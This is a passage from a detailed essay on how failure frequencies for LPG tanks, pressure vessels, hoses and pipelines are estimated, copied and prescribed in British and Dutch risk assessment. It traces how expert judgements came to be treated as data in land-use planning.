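O'Donnell, Phillips and Winter (2004), in *A New Estimate of the Likelihood of Spontaneous Catastrophic Failure*, tried to settle the matter with a worldwide count. They worked for two British engineering consultancies, and BP provided funding and technical help. They looked for cases of "cold catastrophic failure", in which a tank in normal operation bursts because a manufacturing defect grows into a brittle fracture. They found no clear example in ten accident databases that held perhaps 20,000 separate events.

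For the exposure, they used industry figures of about 50 million LPG tanks worldwide in 2000. Small tanks had accumulated about 679 million vessel-years, and tanks for more than 6.6 tonnes 3.36 million. They concluded that the failure rate was no more than 0.1 cpm for large tanks and 0.001 cpm for small ones.

| Tanks counted | Vessel-years without a failure | Upper limit, 50% confidence (cpm) | Upper limit, 95% confidence (cpm) |
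|---|---|---|---|
| British trade survey, 1983 | 280,000 | 2.5 | 10.7 |
| British trade survey, extended to 1992 | about 740,000 | 0.94 | 4.1 |
| Europe, Sooby and Tolchard | about 26 million | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| Large tanks worldwide, O'Donnell and colleagues | 3.36 million | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Large tanks in Europe and North America only | 1.56 million | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Small tanks worldwide | 679 million | 0.001 | 0.0044 |

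Every row shows no failures, yet the limits run from 0.001 to 10.7 cpm. Anyone choosing among them has to decide which tanks resemble the one in question.

HSE kept 2 cpm because most of the tanks in the British survey were small. O'Donnell and colleagues agreed that size matters, because a large tank has more weld metal and so is more likely to contain a dangerous defect. They responded by counting large tanks separately, but this left them with half a per cent of the experience.

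That remainder is also the least certain part of the count. They had to work from rough ratios of large tanks to small ones, ranging from 1 in 50 in Europe to about 1 in 500 in the United States. More than half of the large-tank experience came from outside Europe and North America, where, as they acknowledge, the accident databases are not presented as complete. A tank that burst there in 1985 could be missing from the failures even though its years of service are included in the exposure. Without those regions, the 95 per cent limit is 1.9 cpm, almost exactly HSE's figure.

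The figure of 0.1 cpm comes from the second method, a computer model of how cracks grow in steel, and not from the count. Even the 50 per cent limit from the count for large tanks is twice as high, and demonstrating 0.1 cpm with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million vessel-years, nine times the number available.

### What the crack model adds

The model randomly draws a defect and a toughness for the steel, then calculates whether the defect would break the vessel under its normal load. O'Donnell and colleagues ran it 10 million times for each of three real tanks, two large ones in Scotland and Denmark and a small one in Poland. For the Scottish tank at −10°C, it produced 7,003 failures.

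Before a tank enters service, the manufacturer fills it with water and raises the pressure to, for example, 1.4 times the design pressure. The researchers assumed that any simulated tank that would have failed this proof test never entered service, which left 58 failures. The test also squeezes the steel at the tip of any surviving crack, which makes it harder for the crack to start growing again. Allowing for this effect reduced the failures to five. The researchers then divided the lifetime probability by 15 years, the average age of a tank, to get an annual rate.

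Their explanation is convincing as engineering. An LPG tank works under mild conditions, and a proof test is very good at finding defective ones. But the two adjustments for the test reduce the Scottish tank's calculated failure rate by a factor of 1,400, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that every tank had a proper test. The distribution of defects came from thick steel vessels that the British nuclear industry had examined. The researchers mention newer work suggesting that small defects could be up to ten times as common as they assumed, but they found that the calculated rate stayed low when they allowed for this.

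The model also covers only normal operation. Raising the pressure to the safety valve's setting makes failure about a hundred times as likely, and cooling the tank to −40°C makes it about ten times as likely. The researchers judged overfilling and extreme cooling too rare to change the overall rate, but their evidence for this, which they call anecdotal, is the weakest in the analysis.

### Which failures count

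The database search found four incidents that needed a closer look. In 1986 a refrigerated carbon dioxide tank failed in Britain. In 1962 a weld failed on an unpressurised propane tank in Japan, where hydrogen sulphide in the propane had helped a crack to grow. Two American vessels failed in 1984 after their pressure rose too high, one because of a badly designed vent line and the other because rust had jammed the relief valve.

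O'Donnell and colleagues excluded all four, and each exclusion makes sense given their question. They were less sure about the British tank, so they repeated the calculation with one failure instead of none. This raises the best estimate for large tanks from zero to 0.3 cpm, with a range of 0.016 to 1.4 cpm. Counting that one tank is therefore enough to put the best estimate above the 0.1 cpm they recommend.

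A bursting tank can kill people nearby whether the cause is a jammed relief valve or a bad weld. Both large releases in Smith and Warwick's survey came from overloaded vessels, so under these rules the survey would have had no relevant failures. The rules also exclude external corrosion, impact and fire, so only the 1 cpm that HSE assigns to defects in the vessel is comparable with the figure of 0.1 cpm.

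If the true rate were 1 cpm, the world's large tanks would have had about three such bursts by 2000 on average, and the chance of none would be 3.5 per cent. For Europe and North America alone, the chance of none would be 21 per cent. The count therefore suggests, but does not prove, that HSE's rate for defects is somewhat high for large LPG tanks. HSE was right not to go much lower on this evidence.

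At the provisional Italian rate of about 0.6 cpm for major failures, small tanks would have had more than 400 major failures in the 679 million vessel-years of the worldwide count, but O'Donnell and colleagues accepted none. Most of the Italian failures may have had other causes or been less violent than a burst. Accident databases may also miss many failures of small tanks. Either way, 0.001 cpm cannot be the rate of serious failures from all causes in small LPG tanks.

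### Adding a count to what engineers already believed

A confidence limit uses only the count, but engineers usually have some idea of the rate beforehand. Bayesian updating uses both. The analyst describes the earlier belief as a probability distribution over possible rates, called the prior, and then updates it with the count.

For failure rates, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution. It has two settings, a shape a and an exposure b, and its mean is a/b. After n failures in T vessel-years, the updated distribution is also a gamma, and its mean is

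**(a + n) ÷ (b + T)**

The prior therefore acts like an earlier survey that found a failures in b vessel-years.

Suppose two analysts both estimate 1 cpm, one with weak confidence (a shape of 0.5) and the other with strong confidence (a shape of 5).

| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent earlier survey | 0.5 failures in 0.5 million vessel-years | 5 failures in 5 million vessel-years |
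| Mean before the count (cpm) | 1 | 1 |
| 5th to 95th percentile before the count (cpm) | 0.004 to 3.8 | 0.39 to 1.8 |
| Mean after a million vessel-years with no failure (cpm) | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Mean after a million vessel-years with one failure (cpm) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean after a million vessel-years with three failures (cpm) | 2.3 | 1.3 |

A table of default values would show 1 cpm for both analysts, although the same evidence should change their estimates by very different amounts. After a million years without a failure, the analyst who held the estimate weakly lowers it to about 0.33 cpm, while the one who held it strongly lowers it only to about 0.83 cpm.

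This is a practical reason to publish the range along with the number. The COVO analysts' range of 0.63 to 46 cpm is much closer to a weak prior than a strong one, but the Purple Book left it out. An official who wants to update the figure with new data therefore has to guess how much weight the old one deserves, and will tend to give a decades-old default a strong prior whether or not the evidence justifies it.

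Analysts using this method can also count the same evidence twice. Updating a 1 cpm prior with Smith and Warwick's two failures gives 3.1 cpm for the weak believer and 1.3 cpm for the strong one. But the Dutch figure came partly from their 1974 survey, and the 1981 survey probably includes some of the same vessels, so the second count is not fully new information. Analysts need to know where a prior came from as well as how wide it is. If it came from a specialist's opinion, they also need a sound way of asking for that opinion, and formal procedures exist for this.

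### Accidents without a count of tanks

Analysts have usually found the exposure harder to count than the failures. In 2006 Keeley and Prinja at HSE's laboratory collected reports of pressure vessel failures in Britain, western Europe and the United States. According to HSE, they did not calculate a failure rate, because they had no reliable figure for the number of vessels in service.

The British and Dutch project on failure rates tried to count both. Its 2012 report covers a feasibility study by HSE's laboratory, RIVM and the consultancy White Queen. They chose to study breaks in the bodies of pressure vessels and pipes at the sites with the largest stocks of dangerous substances.

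Analysts recorded the accidents in Storybuilder, a program that diagrams each accident as a path from its causes to its consequences. For each safety barrier that failed, the analyst records whether people had failed to provide, use, maintain or monitor it, and which part of the company's management lay behind that. Analysts have entered about 18,000 Dutch workplace accidents and 1,124 chemical accidents into the program.

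The Dutch accidents from 2008 and 2009 included no pressure vessel failures and six pipe failures at the largest sites. Corrosion caused three of the pipe failures, fatigue caused one, and high temperature or pressure caused the other two. Among 975 British incidents, 23 involved a mechanical failure of the vessel or pipe itself, 19 in pipes and four in closed storage tanks.

The Dutch accidents also show how much a table of equipment failures leaves out. In 65 per cent of the 61 releases, the substance escaped from intact equipment because someone had opened the system or left it open to the air. Better counts of burst vessels would not help an analyst estimate how often this happens.

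Storybuilder shows which causes are more common than others. In the Dutch data, for example, 44 per cent of the known barrier failures came from not providing an adequate barrier and 24 per cent from poor maintenance. These percentages help an inspector decide what to look at, but nobody can turn them into a failure frequency without knowing how many pipes and tanks there are.

Counting the pipes and tanks was much harder than finding the accidents. RIVM staff studied 20 Dutch sites and the British team studied 12. The operators' safety reports gave the British team a reasonable idea of the number of large pressurised tanks. When RIVM checked the Dutch reports against other sources, it found them unreliable even for the number of these tanks. Staff could count spherical tanks quite accurately on Google Earth, but could not see equipment inside buildings. Only one Dutch company's report, from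 an LPG storage firm, gave the total length of pipe accurately.

Even the accident records had gaps. HSE kept records in its main system for up to seven years and deleted older ones that it did not consider critical. It had probably lost the link between some incidents from about 2002 to 2006 and the sites where they happened, so the team could not tell whether to count them. Laws and databases also differ on what separates a pressure vessel from an ordinary tank, so the team often had to go back to the original description of an accident to see what had broken.

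The report's best proposal is that inspectors record how many similar valves or tanks a site has when they investigate an accident. Investigators usually ask this already, because the same thing might happen to them too, but nobody writes the answer down in a form that others can use. The project team estimated that analysing 150 to 250 British investigations a year would take only 30 person-days, and expected to need about ten years to fill the database. They also noted that industry was very reluctant to share data with regulators, and that the update of Dutch frequencies that Beerens and colleagues had called for never took place.

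Ten years of such records would help with pipe failures, hose failures and small leaks, which happen often enough to count, but would do little for burst tanks. If the two countries had 10,000 pressurised storage tanks between them at the largest sites, a decade would give 100,000 vessel-years. If no tank burst in that time, the 95 per cent upper limit on the burst rate would be 30 cpm, far above every national default.

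### Counts that worked

Offshore oil and gas has better records. After the Piper Alpha platform fire in 1988, HSE sent every company operating in the British part of the North Sea a questionnaire about each installation, its systems, and the equipment in each system: valves, metres of pipe, and 14 types of pressure vessel. The answers came on paper and varied in accuracy, and engineers had to separate systems that companies had combined. Operators then took over updating their own entries.

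With this exposure and the reported leaks, analysts could calculate real rates, and Spouge's 2005 set of generic leak frequencies draws on the database. According to HSE, analysts also often apply the offshore rates to chemical plants on land, usually after adjusting them by expert judgement. The data are good, but they come from crowded platforms with oil wells and salt air. Adjusting them for a plant in the countryside brings back the kind of unmeasured factor that counting was supposed to replace.

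Wind turbine failures are easier to count because the turbines stand in the open. RIVM has updated the turbines' failure frequencies using incidents from 2001 to 2020, taken from a database now run by Scotland Against Spin, a group that campaigns against wind farms. There were enough cases to separate accidents in which only the rotor falls from those in which the whole housing falls too. RIVM also dropped an option for calculating how air resistance affects a broken blade, because a simplified version would have given false precision.

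A model of how pipes break predicted 0.7 ruptures a year across the Dutch gas transmission network, which Gasunie runs, but the records showed 0.25. RIVM's method therefore applies a factor of 0.357 (0.25 divided by 0.7) to the frequency of damage by diggers on Gasunie's pipelines. Three decimal places are too many for a ratio of two rounded numbers, but the correction is sound. It also shows that a respectable fracture model can be wrong by nearly a factor of three, and O'Donnell and colleagues had no failures to check their model against.

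Many chemical plant frequencies have had no such correction. RIVM's *Verslag PrIO 17 maart 2026* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on the calculation rules, calls the failure frequencies for loading and unloading outdated and traces them to the COVO study. These operations happen thousands of times a year at many sites, so a new count of their failures should be much easier than a count of burst tanks.

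### Borrowing a frequency for new equipment

New equipment has no failure record, so analysts have long borrowed frequencies from similar equipment. RIVM found no failure data for gasholders, the large low-pressure gas stores, so it modelled them on atmospheric storage tanks, whose own rupture frequency was an assumption.

The energy transition has made borrowing more important, because companies plan to move hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide through pipelines, some of which now carry natural gas. RIVM's July 2025 rules for pipelines, *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module V*, cover both substances and give the reasoning in their explanatory notes.

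For carbon dioxide pressurised enough to be a liquid or nearly as dense as one, the rules use the failure frequency for pipelines carrying other chemicals. The conditions for using it come mostly from a study by the engineering firm Bilfinger Tebodin. An operator who reuses an old pipeline must inspect its walls and requalify it. Water would make the carbon dioxide corrosive, so the operator must dry the pipe thoroughly and limit the carbon dioxide's water content. If a pipeline does not meet the conditions, the operator must derive a frequency in consultation with the authorities, but few operators will have the data to do so.

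Another condition for using the borrowed method is that the pipe meet the Dutch pipeline standard, but a pipe that meets it can still tear further than the method assumes. The method assumes that a rupture tears open one 12-metre length of pipe and stops at the weld. The standard allows a tear to run through as many as five lengths, and the pressure of escaping carbon dioxide stays high for a long time, which can keep a tear going.

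RIVM first looked for accident statistics on hydrogen pipelines, but found them almost only for narrow pipes. The data covered a few thousand kilometre-years in total, too few to derive a frequency with useful margins. By the formula for no failures, even if no pipe had ruptured in 3,000 kilometre-years, the 95 per cent upper limit would be one rupture per thousand kilometres a year. At that rate, a network of 10,000 kilometres would have ten ruptures a year, compared with Gasunie's one every four years.

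RIVM then compared the causes of failure in hydrogen and natural gas pipelines, again using a study by Bilfinger Tebodin, and concluded that the natural gas frequency could also apply to hydrogen pipelines that met certain conditions. The gas may be no hotter than 50°C and its pressure no higher than 80 bar above atmospheric. Because hydrogen can make steel brittle, RIVM wants a separate investigation beyond those limits. Valves and flanges must be tight enough for hydrogen, which leaks more easily than natural gas. The companies on the project's advisory committee said they could meet the conditions.

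This is a better use of judgement than the division by ten in the COVO study, because RIVM looked for a count, explained why it was not enough, compared the causes one by one and stated where the borrowed figure stops applying. But comparing causes works only for the ones that people have thought of, and nobody has run a large network on hydrogen for long enough to find the others. NIPV's *Verslag community of practice waterstofdragers 26 maart 2026* (2026) records a speaker at a Dutch meeting on hydrogen describing the failure frequency of a hydrogen pipeline as comparable to that of a methane pipeline. That is a reasonable expectation, but in a few years people may take it for a measurement.

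Analysts can also borrow the calculation method. Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch energy network operators, commissioned a study of hydrogen in pipes below 16 bar, for which no official calculation method existed. The analysts followed the method for high-pressure pipelines as closely as they could, and called their risk calculation rudimentary.

RIVM is more cautious about the other inputs. Published estimates of how often escaping hydrogen ignites differ, so RIVM assumes that it always ignites, within 20 seconds. For natural gas, the probability of ignition never exceeds 0.8. RIVM also does not apply Gasunie's correction factor to hydrogen. Because there is little experience with hydrogen in high-pressure gas pipelines, it assigns every hydrogen operator a factor of 1. All else being equal, the calculated frequency of a rupture caused by digging is therefore 2.8 times as high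 for a hydrogen pipeline as for the same pipeline carrying Gasunie's natural gas.

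## How expert judgement came to be treated as data

A judgement starts to look like data when people copy the number and leave out the remarks that came with it. This has happened several times to the failure frequency for loading hoses. Its history is unusually well documented because an analyst at the risk management firm DNV went looking for its origin. DNV's guideline for liquefied natural gas (LNG) gave 40 leaks and 4 ruptures per million hours for the hoses that load and unload ships. *Searching for the source of a hose leak frequency* (DNV, 2015) traces these figures back through RIVM's 2009 manual, the Purple Book and the COVO study to several older publications.

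| Publication | Failures per million hours | What the figures covered |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs, 1971 | 4.12 | Hoses and joints of a domestic washing machine, in a worked example that gave no source |
| Green and Bourne, 1972 | 4 and 40 | Lightly and heavily stressed hoses, in a textbook table of hydraulic and pneumatic components |
| Welker, 1976 | 20, with a range from 4 to 40 | Hose ruptures on land, to be doubled for ships |
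| COVO study, 1981 | 4 and 40 | Ruptures of lightly and heavily stressed hoses |
| Purple Book, 1999 | 4 ruptures, 40 leaks | Road tankers and rail tank wagons |
| RIVM's manual, 2009 | 4 ruptures, 40 leaks | Road tankers, rail tank wagons and ships |

The analyst found no count of hoses or of failed hoses behind any of these figures.

### How the range and the conditions disappeared

Welker gave a median and a range. The COVO analysts, who cited Welker, used the two ends of that range as separate values for two kinds of hose, and the Purple Book kept the lower one. The Purple Book's default frequency for hose ruptures is therefore the bottom of Welker's range, a fifth of the median. At a site that transfers liquid for 1,000 hours a year, the default implies one rupture in 250 years, while Welker's median implies one in 50. The Purple Book also omits the COVO range for pressure vessels.

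The conditions attached to the rate were dropped next. The rate of 4 per million hours was for lightly stressed hoses, but the default applies to any road tanker hose, however heavily stressed. RIVM's 2009 manual then extended the figures to ships, although they were not based on counted failures. Welker had told users to double the rate for ships, and the Purple Book had based its ship figures on a count of spills in Rotterdam harbour.

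Because of the lost conditions, the default may be too low, since tanker hoses get hard use, or too high, since most of the original failures may have been small leaks. Green and Bourne did not say whether their failed hoses had ruptured, but for hydraulic and pneumatic components in general they attributed 80 per cent of failures to leaks and 20 per cent to blockages. If their 4 per million hours included leaks of every size, the rate of ruptures must be lower, perhaps much lower.

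There is some evidence that the figure is roughly right, despite its bad history. Welker also mentioned a US Coast Guard report that gave 8 spills of more than 1,000 gallons per million hours of cargo transfer, mostly from failed hoses. The DNV analyst could not identify the report, but a spill rate probably comes from records of spills, and this one is only twice the default for ruptures. Still, nobody can tell how far to trust the default, or how much new evidence should change it.

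In this case, new evidence would be easy to get. If 250 sites each transferred liquid for 1,000 hours a year, we would expect one rupture a year across all the sites if the default were right, five if Welker's median were right, and ten if the value for heavily stressed hoses were right. A few years of records would show which is nearest. DNV calls it disappointing that people kept reusing the old figure when they could have collected much better ones, and suggests that users may trust it more because they cannot see where it came from.

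### Many references, few sources

The references for the hose figure would have reassured a reader who checked them. The COVO analysts cited Welker and Jacobs. Welker cited engineering judgement, Green and Bourne, and a 1971 paper by Siccama, and offered Jacobs as an independent check.

Siccama estimates about one serious incident per 3,000 tank-years for storage tanks around Rotterdam but gives no frequency for hoses. Green and Bourne may have taken their lower value from Jacobs, since 4.12 rounds to 4 and Jacobs's paper came out the year before their book. If they did, Welker was comparing two values based on the same washing-machine figure.

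Other books also drew on Green and Bourne's textbook, *Reliability Technology*. *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a handbook many chemical engineers use, reproduces the textbook's table, so an analyst who looks up the Dutch default there will find the same 4 per million hours and may take it as confirmation. The handbook's introduction to its failure data warns that many references quote the same data, so agreement between several sets is not necessarily evidence that they are valid. It offers its figures mainly as illustrations and advises engineers to go back to the original literature. An engineer who does so for the hose figure will reach *Reliability Technology*, which gives no source for it.

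The same thing happened with pressure vessels on a larger scale. Logtenberg's 1998 review for TNO found sources copying from one another, and HSE's list of vessel rates contains 6.5 cpm five times, very probably from the same two failures. Bragatto and colleagues trace much of current practice to two area studies of the early 1980s, the COVO study and a British study of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. In both, experts adapted older records to the process industries. They write that people still trust these values "due to the lack of alternatives". That is a fair reason to use a figure, but its adoption by another handbook is no reason to trust it more.

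Failure frequencies can be copied without hiding their source. RIVM took its frequencies for above-ground natural gas piping from European data on transmission pipelines. It reported that it had found nothing useful on above-ground piping in the literature or databases, and that the Dutch gas industry's records contained no relevant leaks or ruptures. Readers can therefore judge whether a pipe on supports inside a fenced site is similar enough to one buried under a field, and look for better data if it is not.

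### Where extra digits come from

DNV's guideline added the 40 leaks and 4 ruptures to get a total of 44 per million hours. The second digit makes the total look more exact than either part, but it depends entirely on the Purple Book's assumption that leaks are exactly ten times as common as ruptures. If leaks were eight times as common, the total would be 36, and if they were twelve times as common, it would be 52. The assumption also gives a leak rate of 40 for lightly stressed hoses, which happens to equal the COVO rupture rate for heavily stressed ones, so a careless reader could mistake the match between two unrelated numbers for agreement.

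Analysts in the oil industry also divide generic frequencies into parts. API 581, a recommended practice of the American Petroleum Institute, helps refineries decide which equipment to inspect first. According to the software company Cenosco, the method calculates an item's probability of failure by multiplying the generic frequency for that type of equipment by a factor for the quality of the site's management and a factor for the damage the item has probably suffered. The generic frequencies cover four hole sizes, from a small leak to a rupture, and a vessel's total is the sum of the four. Adding large and small numbers produces extra digits, however rough the numbers are.

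The method had a more modest origin than its tables suggest. Kaley (2025), in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*, recalls that an industry group began work in 1993 by reviewing a DNV method. The group thought personal computers were not powerful enough for a fully quantitative method, so it aimed for simplified ways of estimating failure rates and consequences. The group's 1995 report developed into public software in 2000 and a numbered API document in 2008.

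Simplified rates are good enough for deciding what to inspect first. If the generic frequency for vessels is five times too high, the error is the same for every vessel, and a badly corroded one still ranks above a sound one. The error starts to matter when an engineer compares vessels with pumps, and matters most when somebody compares the result with a legal limit. Kaley credits the method with far fewer leaks over thirty years. Some of that improvement may be due to the American process safety rules that came just before it, but it is reasonable to think that better-aimed inspections helped. Kaley nevertheless wants the committee to retire API 581 and develop a fully quantitative successor, now that companies have the data and computing power.

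### One manual and one program

In the Netherlands, old judgements became binding after the limit for individual risk entered the law in 2004. According to *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013), lawmakers did not want compliance with the limit to depend strongly on the choice of model or on expert judgement, for the sake of legal certainty. The benchmark exercise had shown that it did, so the government prescribed a single manual, written by RIVM, and a single program, SAFETI-NL, which is a restricted version of DNV's commercial software.

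In the manual, RIVM explains that decision-makers can use results only if these are verifiable, reproducible and comparable. It does not include accuracy among these requirements. Results based on a wrong frequency are still reproducible and comparable if everyone uses the same frequency. Under the prescription, consultants in 2009 could no longer choose a frequency for a pressure vessel, but the table still contained the one that the COVO analysts had chosen by expert judgement almost thirty years earlier.

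Officials had good reasons to prefer a fixed table. In its report on transport calculations, the Adviesraad Gevaarlijke Stoffen pointed out that once a limit is law, the models behind a decision must be able to stand up in court. An official who refuses a permit because an expert thinks the tank is dangerous can expect the company to bring an expert who disagrees, whereas one who relies on the prescribed program's result of 1.2 in a million only has to show that the inputs were right. People whose decisions come under attack will tend to rely on the calculation, even if they know the expert's judgement contains more information.

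The rules allow exceptions. A local authority may accept different input data where following the manual would give a result that makes no sense. A company may also use another calculation method, but only if the minister approves it after consulting RIVM. The method must be better validated for the case, well documented and available to competitors. Uijt de Haag and colleagues counted two requests for another method in five years. The authorities rejected one at once because it lacked information. The other, for a model of burning gas jets at a natural gas plant, met the requirements after a long investigation, on condition that others could use it too. The model predicted shorter flames and so a smaller risk contour, but it did not concern failure frequencies.

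The program improved slowly because of the five-year rule for changing inputs and because any software update required a change in the law. By 2013 the Dutch version lagged behind the international one.

Meanwhile, people with little experience of the calculations began doing them. To get a licence, an organisation had to send one employee on a four-day course. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, including some authorities that wanted to check the work. They shared roughly 250 risk assessments a year, so most can have done only one or two. Flanders, by comparison, had 23 recognised experts in 12 companies. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that the quality of the Dutch assessments varied strongly and that some users treated the work as filling in blanks. Someone with so little training has little reason to suspect that the vessel frequency has a doubtful past, which an experienced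 analyst may know.

### The advice that called it a ritual

The advisory council's 2010 advice, which had "ritual" in its title, used the worst accident at an LPG filling station as its case study. This is a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE), in which a tank of liquefied gas bursts and its contents flash into vapour, which often burns as a fireball. Van Xanten and four others from the council later set out the argument in English. They considered quantitative risk assessment valuable but criticised the way the Netherlands had prescribed it.

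They found the explosion model well documented, but it took them an extensive investigation to trace its probability to the three nuclear-era surveys and the COVO study's unexplained division by ten. Van Xanten and colleagues add that the many Dutch reports published since then wrongly give the impression that the figures rest on newer cases.

Pasman, who also wrote the 2011 history of the Dutch frequencies, was one of the five, so the council's findings and his history are not independent audits. Better confirmation comes from RIVM. It had reason to defend the figures, but its staff reported that the original data date from the 1960s and that the choices made since are not always well documented.

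The case study's most useful part is its test of how much the probability matters. At a filling station that sells 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year and is supplied by road tankers without heat-resistant coating, the one-in-a-million risk contour lies 50 metres from the filling point.

| Probability of a BLEVE during unloading | Distance of the contour (m) |
|---|---|
| Prescribed value | 50 |
| 50 per cent higher | 100 |
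| Ten times higher | 190 |

If the distance increases linearly with the logarithm of the probability over the first stretch, a probability only 4 per cent higher would move the contour by 5 metres. Nobody knows the chance of a tanker exploding to anywhere near that precision, yet everyone who follows the manual gets 50 metres. Van Xanten and colleagues call this robustness artificial because it comes from a policy decision to fix the inputs, which hides how sensitive the result is to them.

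They also calculated the distance within which at least half of the people exposed to a burning 26.7-tonne tanker would die, using three published curves for the effect of heat. The Dutch curve gave 200 metres, the British one 130 and the one in Lees's handbook 70. The Dutch method is thus pessimistic about what a fireball does to people, which partly makes up for an optimistic failure frequency. This supports, at least for fires, the state secretary's later argument that countries end up with similar distances. Correcting only one of the two inputs could therefore make the result worse.

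The council members also found that RIVM had kept an input it had reason to think was wrong. In the manual, the chance that escaping gas ignites immediately depends on how much escapes. Physically, it depends more on the cause, because a fire under the tank will certainly ignite the gas, while a collision may not. RIVM wrote that it had kept the distinction by volume to stay as close as possible to earlier risk assessments. It was treating earlier results like measurements that new calculations should match, although those results were also calculated.

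### What the government conceded

The first official response came within two months, in answers to written questions from members of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2010). The minister, Huizinga-Heringa, promised to judge the advice after studying it and hearing from RIVM. In the next answer, the minister already gave the impression that people near hazardous sites ran no more risk than previously assumed. The minister wrote that the method was generally realistic and in places conservative, so the calculated risks were usually on the high side.

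The full reply of February 2011 was more careful. Besides the limited expert judgement and incomplete records, the state secretary, Atsma, conceded that uncertainty in the failure data could lead to risks being "overestimated or underestimated". After eight months of study, the government no longer claimed to know the direction of the errors. It still concluded that the method was fit for planning land use and needed no fundamental change.

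In the letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu also agreed with the council that the method was "transparent and robust". In its earlier report, the council had used "robust" to mean only that the result did not depend on who did the calculation, which version of the manual they used or who supplied the program. Uijt de Haag and colleagues evaluated the method in 2013 and used "robust" for a method that leans towards safety when the evidence is poor. They admitted that some historic choices had not done so. A member of parliament who read the letter could easily have understood "robust" in this second sense, or simply as "reliable".

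Atsma's best argument was that the calculation was only one of several protections. Companies must update their permits regularly and use the best available techniques, even those that don't lower the calculated risk. Local authorities must also justify any rise in the number of people who could die in one accident, and can then consider local circumstances that the program leaves out. If these duties work well, a poor failure frequency does less damage. But whether anyone may build a house on a given plot still depends on the contour alone.

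### What a convention can support

There is a strong case for defending a failure frequency that everyone must use as a convention, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Nobody has measured that driving becomes dangerous at 51, and a limit of 48 would be no less rational. Drivers accept the limit because it applies equally to everyone and they know it in advance.

Before the method was prescribed, the width of the zone around a plant could depend on which consultant the company hired. That was unfair to competitors with a stricter consultant and to residents, who had no say in the choice. With a single method, an authority can open the company's input file and rerun the calculation. Inspectors who do so sometimes find that the file differs from the written report, which they could hardly have discovered before. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report fewer arguments between companies and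 authorities and fewer improvised solutions that nobody could justify. Proposals for site-specific calculations are also better supported now. A family that buys a house just outside the contour, or a company that invests in a tank, can rely on the contour staying where it is for some years. Nobody can measure the true frequency, so endless argument about it would take time and money and favour whoever could afford the most experts.

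These benefits come from everyone using the same number, so they would remain even if the frequency were five times too low. The convention can therefore support claims that depend only on consistency, but not claims that the frequency is accurate.

| Claim | Does a common frequency support it? |
|---|---|
| Two companies with identical tanks get the same contour | Yes |
| The result does not depend on the consultant | Mostly, apart from mistakes and remaining modelling choices |
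| A decision will still stand in a few years | Yes, while the inputs stay fixed |
| Ten tanks are riskier for the neighbours than one of the same kind | Yes |
| A well-run plant is safer than a badly run one | No, both get the same frequency |
| A better valve is worth its price | No, unless somebody justifies a lower frequency for it |
| Ammonia is safer by barge than by rail | No, that needs the right ratio between two frequencies |
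| A person living at the contour has a yearly chance of one in a million of being killed | No |

The last claim is the one residents care about, and the law is written in its terms. If large releases from tanks happen five times as often as the table assumes, a house at the contour has a risk of about five in a million. A parliament could reasonably accept that risk in a crowded country, but the Dutch parliament has not made that decision, because the law and the maps both give one in a million.

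Equal treatment also ignores differences between substances and sites. The prescribed vessel frequency is the same for steam, LPG and chlorine, and the same for a refinery with its own fire brigade and for a roadside filling station. Van Xanten and colleagues complain that the calculation therefore gives planners little information about how to make a site safer. They would rather use the results to compare options than to check whether a limit is met, and would show planners the probability and the consequences of an accident separately. They also want planners to group probabilities into broad classes, because users think the exact numbers are more accurate than they are. The operator of a site just over a class boundary would still have the same grievance as the owner of a house just inside a contour, but there would be fewer such cases.

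The 2013 evaluation by Uijt de Haag and colleagues is the most telling assessment of the convention, because RIVM staff wrote it and one of them had co-written the Purple Book. They judged that the prescribed method had met its most important goal, but they listed users forgetting the uncertainty among the reasons its validity may erode over time. When a few metres can decide whether a house is legal, users have a strong incentive to argue over them, and arguing makes that precision seem real.

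The strict Dutch limit is unlikely to have encouraged the original choice of a low frequency. The COVO analysts settled on 1 cpm by 1981, more than twenty years before the limit became law and some years before the government had a developed policy on dangerous substances. Only a limit they expected could have influenced them.

The suspicion is more plausible as an explanation of why the low figures survived. Once thousands of houses and permits depended on them, adopting a higher frequency would have been expensive. The committee behind the Purple Book knew that new studies mostly gave higher values and kept the old ones, and RIVM kept an ignition rule partly to match earlier results. Neither fact shows that anyone wanted the numbers to be low, because officials who only wanted to avoid upsetting existing decisions would have done the same.

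Since 2012 this pressure has at least been easier to see. *Protocol aanpassing rekenmethodieken Externe Veiligheid* (Gooijer, Laheij and Wolting, 2012) describes a procedure in which specialists derive a new frequency on technical grounds, a separate study works out its consequences for land use, and the ministry considers both before deciding. The process is in principle public, so a ministry that rejected a higher frequency because of the cost would have to do so openly.

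## Methods that state expert judgement openly

Any figure for how often large tanks burst relies partly on judgement, because bursts are too rare to give a reliable frequency from counts alone. Its publishers can choose how much of that judgement to show users. Analysts have tried several ways of showing it, from a remark beside the number to a formal test of the experts.

### Saying where a number came from

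An early public example is the British study of the oil and gas installations around Canvey Island. According to *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the investigation began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery in the area, and the Safety and Reliability Directorate carried it out for HSE. The June 1978 report acknowledges that the investigators had no detailed statistics for tankers carrying pressurised gases.

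Within a month Sir Bernard Braine, a member of parliament, asked the government to start collecting them. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of the British parliament, the minister answered that the Directorate was already running a pilot study of what makes road tankers vulnerable in accidents. By contrast, the hose frequency appeared in one publication after another for decades, with no indication that it wasn't based on a count.

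Openness about uncertainty also gave critics something to attack. In a debate that August, also recorded in Hansard (1978), a speaker called the report's admission of remaining uncertainties "a masterly understatement". Officials who expect such criticism have a reason to publish the number without its uncertainties.

Labelling each frequency "counted", "modelled" or "judged" would help, for example by showing that the Purple Book's harbour spill rate and heat exchanger figure were derived differently. But most failure frequencies, like HSE's 2 cpm for chlorine tanks, mix counts with judgements, so none of these labels fits them.

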